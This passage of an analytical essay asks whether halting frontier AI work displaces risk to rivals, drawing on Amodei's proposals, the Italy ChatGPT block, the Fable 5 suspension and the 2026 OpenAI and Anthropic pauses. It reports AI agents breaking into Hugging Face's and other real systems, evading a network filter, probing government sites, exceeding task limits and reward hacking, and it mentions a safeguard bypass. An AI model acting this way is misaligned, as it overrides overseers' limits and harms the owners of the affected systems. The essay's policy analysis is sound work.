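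That objection is partly about safety and partly about power. Amodei worries about what an authoritarian government would do with AI that works exactly as intended. This harm is different from losing control of AI, and the catch-up test can account for both only if someone decides how much worse one is than the other. A person who thinks Chinese control would be nearly as bad as an AI takeover will want a very large lead before accepting a national pause.

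In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that if rivals can catch up within months, a country that gives up its safety rules to stay ahead trades lasting protection for a brief advantage. This is a good argument against removing ordinary safety rules. It is less likely to persuade people who expect AI to become decisive within the next year or two, since they might think a brief advantage is enough.

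Most of the displacement argument does not apply to a coordinated halt. Alexander complained that people confuse coordinated and one-sided pauses in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue he wrote for Astral Codex Ten before *Against SURA*. A supporter keeps proposing that the United States and China both pause, and an opponent keeps answering that China would race ahead while the United States stood still. The supporter would rather discuss the real difficulties, such as China refusing to join or secretly breaking the agreement.

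In March 2026 protesters asked the AI companies to commit to stopping if every other company in the world agreed to stop. Anthropic had shown interest, but its new policy did not explicitly commit to this, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026). Scott Alexander thought the demand was reasonable but very unlikely to succeed. Such a commitment carries no risk of displacement, so a company that gives displacement as its only reason for continuing should find it easy to make.

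In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes three steps to slow progress instead of halting it. First, companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic has committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help. The third step is an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research.

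In the second essay he calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He proposes a law with five parts. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally. Government agencies or authorized outsiders would test the models and could block dangerous ones. The law would make the evaluators inside companies mandatory. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Regulators could also stop companies from training or using models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day waiting period on itself, with an exception for safety work.

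A waiting period that applies to all American companies does not help one of them overtake another, but it could reduce their lead over China. If the companies did no other useful work in the meantime, two waits of 90 days would use up six months, the low end of Amodei's estimate of that lead. The loss would be smaller than that, because human researchers could keep working and followers would have fewer new models to learn from. But the rule would matter most when AI does most of the research, which is also when waiting would slow a company the most. This is probably why Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports while it negotiates.

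The second essay also rejects the usual argument for racing, which is to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Amodei says Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means adopting good practices that competitors copy because customers and recruits want them. He thinks this works better for the leading company but still works for others. That weakens the case for staying in front and is hard to reconcile with a comment on the critic's list, attributed to Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place".

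Some critics oppose coordination because they fear that, if it worked, it would concentrate power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier AI would let established companies write the terms and shut others out, and that nobody would control the officials with the power to stop AI. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, considers concentrated power the greatest risk and thinks competition between many developers, including open-weight ones, is the best protection against it.

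The risk that an agreement entrenches the leading companies depends on what it restricts. If it caps the capability of new models, smaller companies can still reach the cap, gradually eroding the leaders' advantage. Requiring expensive licences or limiting who may buy chips would protect the leaders much more. Companies that coordinate without a law also risk prosecution as a cartel, as Brazil's soy traders found. Amodei suggests that governments could give AI companies limited exemptions from competition law for safety work, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Exemptions would have to be narrow, or companies could use them to divide up the market.

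Naam says he would reconsider if he came to believe that a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. So his disagreement with supporters of a halt is more about how dangerous the models are than about competition. If the risk is small, having several powerful companies check one another is worth more than a few months of delay, but more competitors make the problem worse if each new developer adds a separate chance of catastrophe.

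A pause would also delay the benefits of AI, which the test leaves out. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A year's delay could be fatal for people who are ill now. Katja Grace thinks the harm from stopping too much is still tiny compared with the harm from stopping too little. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that a society that stopped AI would probably restart it eventually if it were so useful. Her argument is convincing if the chance of extinction is anywhere near the figures in the examples above, but much less so for someone who puts it at one in a million.

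Secret violations are a harder problem for a coordinated halt. An agreement that binds every known developer leaves a hidden project with no competition, so the project would gain more from cheating than it could from an open race. The time it would need to catch up depends mainly on how much computing power it could obtain secretly. Large training runs need many scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes them easier to find than a small biology laboratory. But better training methods could make smaller runs dangerous, and inspectors would then have much more to look for.

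## What the AI halts since 2023 displaced

No published evidence shows that an AI halt has pushed dangerous work towards a less careful developer. This is only mildly reassuring, because the halts on development have been short and partial, and hardly anyone has collected the data needed to detect displacement.

Some halts stop people from using a model, while others stop a company from developing one. A user who loses access to a model can switch to another within minutes, and the switch may show up in sales data. When a company stops training, customers notice nothing at first. Any gain for a rival would appear months later, in models the rival might have built anyway.

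### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned about four weeks later. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store their code. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered.

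A drop that large is hard to believe. ChatGPT was four months old, and Kreitmeir and Raschky noted that nobody had reliable figures on how widely people used it. Even if a third of Italian programmers had relied on it and all of them had stopped working, output would have fallen by only a third.

Later estimates are smaller or mixed. *Beyond Code* (2025) puts the immediate fall at 8.7 percent. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky extended their comparison to more than 36,000 programmers. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more during the block, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks.

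Some users got round the block, and it did not cover GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. The studies measure programmers' output, so they cannot show how much of the recovery came from workarounds, other tools or a return to old methods. The share from workarounds matters for privacy because anyone who got round the block was still sending data to OpenAI.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

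Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use Mythos 5. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

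Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to work by Amazon researchers, who found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

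Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. During the suspension, Mowshowitz had argued in *AI #173* that a complete fix was impossible, because a model that can repair insecure code must be able to find the flaws in it.

Whether the halt reduced danger depends on what the government was worried about. Anthropic tested eight other models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. Someone who switched to one of them could still do what had prompted the order, which makes the relative harm about 1. But if the government feared that attackers would reach the much stronger Mythos abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards, the replacements were safer. Anthropic wanted its model back on sale, so its tests are not neutral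 evidence.

The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to find and fix flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration in both the cybersecurity and technology industries. Nobody seems to have measured whether any flaws went unfixed for longer as a result.

### Where Fable 5's users went

Most Fable 5 users probably stayed with Anthropic. Its other models kept working, and requests for Fable 5 returned an error that directed users to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to AI Central's *Grounded*. Few companies could have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been available for only three days. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was not an easy alternative, because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its release.

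*Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026), an unsigned analysis, concludes instead that the share of traffic that Anthropic lost went mainly to GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, and measures traffic in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process.

| Vendor | Share, 9–15 June | Share, 23–29 June | Change in points |
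|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| MiniMax | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| Tencent | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Google | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| Xiaomi | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |

These figures do not support that conclusion very well. MiniMax lost more than Anthropic did, and Tencent and DeepSeek lost almost as much, although nobody had suspended their models. The common cause was probably the release on 16 June of GLM-5.2, a cheap, open-weight model that would have taken customers from everyone anyway.

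The daily data support the same conclusion. In early June, developers sent about 63 billion tokens a day to the previous GLM model. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, they sent 50 billion. Traffic to GLM rose to 262 billion the next day, when Z.ai announced the new model. If Fable 5's users had turned to GLM as a replacement, some of the increase should have come on Monday.

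Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens a week, while GLM-5.2's rose by about 2.1 trillion. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7 percent share of the growing market, it would have had about 1 trillion more tokens a week, less than half of GLM-5.2's gain. That share is a high baseline because it comes from the week Fable 5 launched, up from 19.1 percent the week before.

The shares also appear to leave out the older GLM model, which already had 1 to 2 percent of the traffic, and count only GLM-5.2. The listed vendors' shares add up to 100 percent before the suspension but only 95 percent at the end of June, so the weeks may not be fully comparable.

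OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. The investor Tunguz reported that open-weight models produced 69 percent of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify. OpenAI has less than 5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, but about 40 percent of the American companies that use Ramp, a corporate card and payments firm, pay for OpenAI's products.

Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) shows no loss of customers. The share of companies paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4 percent, while OpenAI's share hardly changed. Only 5.8 percent of companies that spent money on AI used platforms like OpenRouter, and 93 percent of those also paid Anthropic. But these figures don't measure how much each company paid, so a company that sent half its work to GLM and kept its Anthropic subscription would look the same as before.

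*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, mainly because of the government's restrictions on Fable 5, then rebounded. Some spending was therefore lost or delayed, but the article doesn't give the amount or trace where the money went.

Fable 5 was not very popular after it came back. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, it accounted for 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month, while OpenAI's flagship accounted for 25 percent of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Ramp blames the price, which was about twice that of the OpenAI model. The suspension and the stricter filter may also have put off some buyers, but a model that expensive would probably have struggled anyway.

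### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. In an August post, OpenAI wrote that the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

 

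OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of the training of its next model, GPT-6 Astra.

Astra was not involved in the break-in, but OpenAI slowed its development for a second reason. On 7 August the company said the model might have reached a critical level of cyber capability, and that it would hold Astra back until it had suitable safeguards (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI announced the two-week training pause on 18 August. Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

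The largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes, stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)). Two days later OpenAI released Astra, which it had built with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)).

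OpenAI seems to have postponed most of the halted work and then done it itself. As with the wells drilled after the Gulf moratorium, the halt's benefit depends on whether the later work was safer. OpenAI tested its models on tasks based on the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI graded its own model on a test it had designed around a failure it already knew about.

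The tighter controls soon failed in a new way. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. As announced, this halt was much broader than the one in August.

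On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assigned tasks. The company skipped that version but continued the line, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra by December.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's main pause also followed incidents in cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three cases, and on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own.

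Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, when the company published its account. Some high-risk environments remained closed until staff could review them or the company had improved its monitoring. The LessWrong commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* judged this pause smaller than OpenAI's, though Anthropic published too little for a proper comparison.

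The same account revealed two earlier halts. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks. In April it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month because staff were creating new ones faster than they could check them. The checks flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the environments, and Anthropic put those back only after fixing them.

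Anthropic's training pause probably overlapped with OpenAI's, so the summer of 2026 is a poor test of what happens when one leading company stops and its closest rival carries on. Outsiders misread the situation in August, when Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as diverging because Anthropic had said on 14 August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its own safeguards.

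The Anthropic and OpenAI pauses are also a poor test of how rivals respond. Anthropic disclosed its pause only when most of it was over, so competitors could not have decided to exploit it before then. OpenAI's competitors had a little more warning, but not enough to change their training plans before OpenAI resumed the work.

### Whether rivals gained customers, money or staff

The table gives the share of companies on Ramp that paid each developer. Ramp revises earlier months, so small differences between rows mean little.

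| Month in 2026 | Halt | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | None for most of the month | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | Training pauses at both companies | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| September | OpenAI's second pause | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October | GPT-6.1 Astra not released | 44.8% | 40.6% |

OpenAI did not lose customers in either month in which it paused. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share rose slightly in August, and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that it rose 1.1 points in September, much faster than Anthropic's. The release of Astra on 3 September could easily explain the September rise and hide any damage from the pause, which began in the last third of that month.

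Anthropic had been gaining share long before October 2026, so its one-point rise that month, while OpenAI's share stayed flat, is weak evidence that shelving GPT-6.1 Astra lost OpenAI new customers. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share was only 16.6 percent in October 2025, while OpenAI's was the same then as a year later. Anthropic gained 28 points in that year, an average of more than two a month, so its October rise was slower than usual.

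Spending does not suggest a move to Anthropic either. Businesses on Ramp spent 13 percent less on Anthropic's tokens in September than in August. But prices were falling quickly at the time, so spending is an unreliable guide to use. Ramp's data can also miss free accounts and employees' personal subscriptions, and its clients use digital finance tools more than most companies do (Inc. Russia, 2026).

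The pauses could also have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, but either Anthropic's stock market listing or OpenAI's heavy losses could explain the difficulty on its own. By the start of December, OpenAI was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, having originally sought $30 billion at a higher valuation, and had put off its own listing until 2027. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which an investor in both companies said had hurt OpenAI. OpenAI was also losing far more money than Anthropic, about $13.5 billion in a quarter compared with $567 million.

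No published data show whether researchers left because of a halt. Few probably did, because the halts were short and the companies had other work for their staff. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers switched from training models to safeguards. These people stayed on the payroll and worked on making AI safer, much as rig crews did maintenance during the Gulf moratorium.

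New releases are weak evidence of whether rivals gained technical ground. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, Reuters reported. Anthropic must have trained the model before then, so the release cannot be a response to the pause. It had more time to respond before Claude Fable 5.2, which was out by December, but it was already releasing new models every few weeks.

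### What to measure in the next halt

Usage is the easiest thing to measure. Ramp already tracks daily token use by some companies, so it could compare customers who had relied on a suspended model with similar customers who had not. If the first group's spending on rivals rose more than the second group's, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of displacement. A new open-weight model released during the halt would affect both groups, so the comparison would avoid much of the confusion in the GLM figures. But the method needs a model that people have used for months, so it would not work for Fable 5, which had been out for three days.

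For a halt on development, the most useful figure is the leader's lead over its closest rival just before and just after the halt. Suppose the lead has been steady at six months and the leader stops for two months. If the rival continues at its usual pace, the lead shrinks to four months. Only a larger drop, say to three months, suggests that the rival sped up. If the lead shrinks only to five months, the rival has slowed down, perhaps because it had less to copy.

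To measure this, evaluators would have to test unreleased models and would need a longer halt. A two-week pause changes the lead by only about that much, and even a six-week delay like the one Amodei described would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in model releases.

Training-compute totals would show whether halted work had ended, been delayed or moved elsewhere. If a company trains less during a halt and never makes up the difference, the work has ended. If its training surges afterwards, the work was only delayed. If a rival uses more computing power for training during the halt than its earlier chip orders and schedules show it had planned, some of the work may have moved there. Companies could give these totals to an outside auditor without publishing them.

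Hiring records should cover both the halt and the months after it, because people take time to change jobs. The best comparison is between the halted teams and other teams at the same company, recording where each person went. Stem cell researchers' moves could be traced through the addresses on their published papers, but much frontier AI research is secret, so payroll records would be needed instead.

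None of these figures measures relative harm. To measure it, outside evaluators would have to count incidents the same way at every company, per unit of training or testing, and include attempts that safeguards stopped. Each company currently chooses which incidents to disclose, so a company that looks hard for problems can appear more dangerous than one that doesn't. Anthropic says it plans to work with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on an independent review of its July incidents. The same review at a competitor would make it possible to compare the two companies.
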